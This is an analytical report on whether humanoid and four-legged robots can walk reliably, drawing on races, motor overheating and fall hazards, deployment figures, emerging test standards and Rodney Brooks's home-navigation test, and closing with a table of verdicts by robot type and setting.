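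The sprint is strong evidence that these machines can run very fast on an indoor track. It is little evidence that they meet the criterion, which doesn't require speed. A robot could pass at walking pace, and near people a slow one may be safer. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that new Chinese standards suggest a maximum of 0.5 metres a second close to people. The sprint winner's average speed was about 23 times that maximum.

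### Heat, wear and falling on people

The best robots finish races in an hour at most, which is much shorter than a working day. In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that makes a humanoid robot copy a person's movements. The robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when it crouched, and it would shut down and collapse if it operated for too long.

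Overheating has also limited Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI, said that a year or two ago a G1 could carry a couple of kilograms for about five minutes, then needed 30 to 60 minutes to cool. It can now work for 5 to 15 minutes with 10 minutes of rest. Over an eight-hour shift, that raises its working time from 37–69 minutes to 2.7–4.8 hours. The G1 might therefore just meet the criterion's four hours, although Knuhtsen was describing work in general, not walking over obstacles.

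The problem may not affect every design. Unitree builds low-priced robots with cheaper parts, and researchers know more about its machines because so many laboratories buy them. A builder that prioritizes cooling can keep motors running hard for 50 minutes, as Honor did with liquid cooling. Chenxi reports that joint temperatures in the half marathon had come down from 70–80°C to about 60°C.

Faults caused by wear are harder to anticipate. Agility's warehouse robots had a cable fault that appeared only when they crouched, so a half marathon might have missed it even if the robot running was old.

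A humanoid is also harder to stop safely than an ordinary industrial robot arm. When an arm detects a problem, cutting its power usually makes it safe, but a humanoid has to keep balancing and falls without power. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and Michele Silva, who works on safety engineering, warned in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that one "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers told Mint that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had killed or seriously hurt, but few humanoids work close to people yet, so this record is weak evidence that they are safe.

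Companies deal with the danger in different ways. Agility keeps its working robots in enclosures, and plans to operate them outside once they can slow or stop when a person comes near. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid will try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, fold up instead of toppling. 1X, which wants to put humanoids into homes, makes its robots light and soft to reduce injuries, but still excludes families with young children from its trial.

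These precautions are sensible, but they also indicate how much the makers trust their robots, since a company confident that its robots wouldn't fall near people would have less need for a cage. Some caution would still be necessary, because even a very reliable robot needs a way to fail safely, and a moving arm can hurt someone even when the legs work perfectly.

### Four-legged robots at work

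The evidence for robust locomotion is stronger for four-legged robots, but even ANYmal's mountain hike supports only a weak claim about reliability. The robot didn't fall, but people had to reattach a shoe, which counts as help under the criterion. With one failure in 2.2 km, the true failure rate could still be as high as one every 460 metres.

Robots in regular use could supply the missing distance. According to 李, the Chinese company Zhishen Technology made 5,000 four-legged robots in half a year, mainly for inspecting power equipment, fighting fires and security patrols. Production on that scale suggests customers find such robots useful. But the production figure doesn't include the distance walked, the number of falls or how often a person had to step in, and some buyers may use their robots only on flat floors.

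Robot makers could settle the question quickly. If 5,000 robots each walked 1 km a day, they would cover 30,000 km in six days. Falls are easy to detect because every robot has a sensor that measures its tilt. A useful report would list all falls and rescues by surface, with stairs listed separately, and include robots that customers returned for repair.

At the 2026 half marathon, the mapping company Amap showed a robot guide dog leading a blind man around obstacles, through narrow gaps and among crowds. This is some evidence of robust locomotion in a setting closer to daily life than a race, but it was one demonstration, and the claim that the robot was fully autonomous comes from Amap itself.

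### Tests and standards

The field has no agreed pass mark for robust locomotion. It does have several tests that could supply parts of one.

Google's Barkour course adapts dog agility trials to four-legged robots. In a 5-by-5-metre space, the robot weaves between poles, climbs over an A-shaped frame and jumps half a metre, starting and finishing on a table. The score runs from 0 to 1, with penalties for failing or skipping an obstacle and for moving too slowly. Caluwaerts and Iscen (2023) report in *Barkour* that small dogs completed the course in about 10 seconds and their robot in about 20. The robot's best runs, in which it cleared every obstacle, scored between 0.75 and 0.9.

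A robot running the Barkour course can get up after a fall and walk back to the start by itself, which is Barkour's most useful feature for measuring robustness. The researchers could therefore run it many times with little human help, and they published how often it failed. But the course stays the same and fits inside a laboratory, so a high score is mainly evidence of agility on these obstacles.

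The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed tests for rescue and bomb-disposal robots, and ASTM International has published them as standards. An operator steers the robot repeatedly over standard ramps, stairs and uneven blocks. Laboratories anywhere can build the same terrain and compare results. However, the results depend partly on the operator's skill, and the tests don't cover the clutter of a home.

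In July 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 18646-5, a standard on the locomotion of robots with two, four or more legs. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, writes that it is the first international standard of its kind and includes tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. According to ISO (2026), it is not meant for checking safety. The final draft also let others choose which kinds of performance to test for a given robot, so two companies could both use the standard and still report on different abilities.

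China's new national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, set minimum figures. Beijing Daily reports that a humanoid must be able to walk steadily at 1 metre a second or more, without a load, on flat ground. A robot could meet this requirement and still fall when it steps over a doorstep. E Lei, who led the drafting of the section on movement, called such figures a floor and not a ceiling.

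Safety standards are further behind. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, however many legs or wheels they have. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), ISO approved the project in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and publication is planned for about May 2028. By mid-2026 the standard had reached the committee draft stage. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists conditions that the standard leaves out, including some where people would most like to send a robot instead of a person: extreme climates, underground use, explosive atmospheres and nuclear sites.

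### The case that locomotion is largely solved

Many roboticists think the hard problems are no longer in locomotion. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that the core unsolved problem is manipulation, and that solving it would unlock over 90% of the value of robots. Brian Machado, who runs Bracket Bot, said dancing is easier than handling objects because "the floor doesn't do anything."

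The record of the past six years supports the view that companies can make robots walk reliably with better parts, more testing and time, without a new idea about walking. Several laboratories have trained four-legged robots in simulation to cross rough ground. The share of humanoid entrants finishing a half marathon rose from about 30% to about 45% in one year, despite a harder course. The remaining failures often have causes that engineers know how to fix, such as hot motors and loose cables.

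Machado's remark fits a stage better than a house. Rugs slide, toys roll and gravel shifts, so the surface under a robot sometimes moves. The strongest reply to this objection is that robots such as ANYmal have coped with moving ground, but those robots had four legs. "Solved in principle" may also be the wrong standard. Reliability usually improves as engineers remove one rare failure after another, and a buyer needs to know how many are left.

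### Brooks's unvisited homes

Rodney Brooks sets a harder test, which is whether a robot can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow paths between furniture. In mid-2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no lab had demonstrated this. He dismisses many humanoid videos as theatre because the "homes" in them are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He now doubts even his 2030 and 2035 dates for products.

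One of the companies Brooks founded has put 55 million floor-cleaning robots into homes. That experience makes him a good judge of how messy homes are, but it doesn't extend to robots with legs. He also runs a company that sells mobile robots for warehouses and factories, so he has a commercial interest in how buyers see humanoids.

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no robot would carry packages from a vehicle to inside the front door before 2028, and he says there has still been no plausible demonstration. A 2019 promotional film showed a humanoid approaching a house with a wide pavement, one electric scooter in the way and three steps. He doubts that robots are much closer to doing even that in reality.

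His argument is strong against humanoids but less complete against four-legged robots. His criterion doesn't require two legs or hands, and a small four-legged robot can already climb stairs and might be able to get around many homes. Its makers would still need to show that it can do so in homes they have never seen, without getting stuck behind a chair or slipping on a rug.

Brooks and the optimists disagree partly about what counts as locomotion. To get around a home, a robot has to keep its balance, recognise obstacles and find a route. Someone who counts only balance can call locomotion nearly solved and still accept that no robot meets Brooks's test. The criterion above includes clutter because a robot that can't get past obstacles isn't much use in a home, even if it stays upright.

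A direct test would be fairly cheap. As with the laundry milestone, an outside tester could pick 29 homes at random and, without clearing the floors, send the robot to every room it can reach without opening a door. The tester would still need longer runs to measure the fall rate.

### Verdicts by robot and domain

None of the evidence above meets the whole criterion or includes a fall rate measured over 300 km of varied ground. Some narrower claims have much better support than others.

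| Robot | Operating domain | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Rough outdoor ground | Ability shown; reliability unproven | Successful trials on mud, snow and mountain paths, but short distances |
| Four-legged | Stairs | Ability shown; reliability unproven | Good results on test stairs, but far fewer than 3,000 flights without a fall |
| Four-legged | Inspection rounds at industrial sites | Probably reached on suitable routes | Thousands of robots made for such work; falls and rescues not reported |
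| Four-legged | Ordinary homes | Not shown | No test in a random sample of homes |
| Humanoid | Indoor running track | High performance only | 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, but another fast robot fell at the barrier |
| Humanoid | Paved roads | Not reached | More than half of the teams failed to finish the 2026 half marathon |
| Humanoid | Enclosed areas of factories and warehouses | Limited use; reliability unproven | Robots do paid work there, but long-term fall rates are missing |
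| Humanoid | Workplaces shared with people | Not reached | Falls remain dangerous, and the safety standard is unfinished |
| Humanoid | Ordinary homes | Not reached | No demonstration that meets Brooks's criterion |
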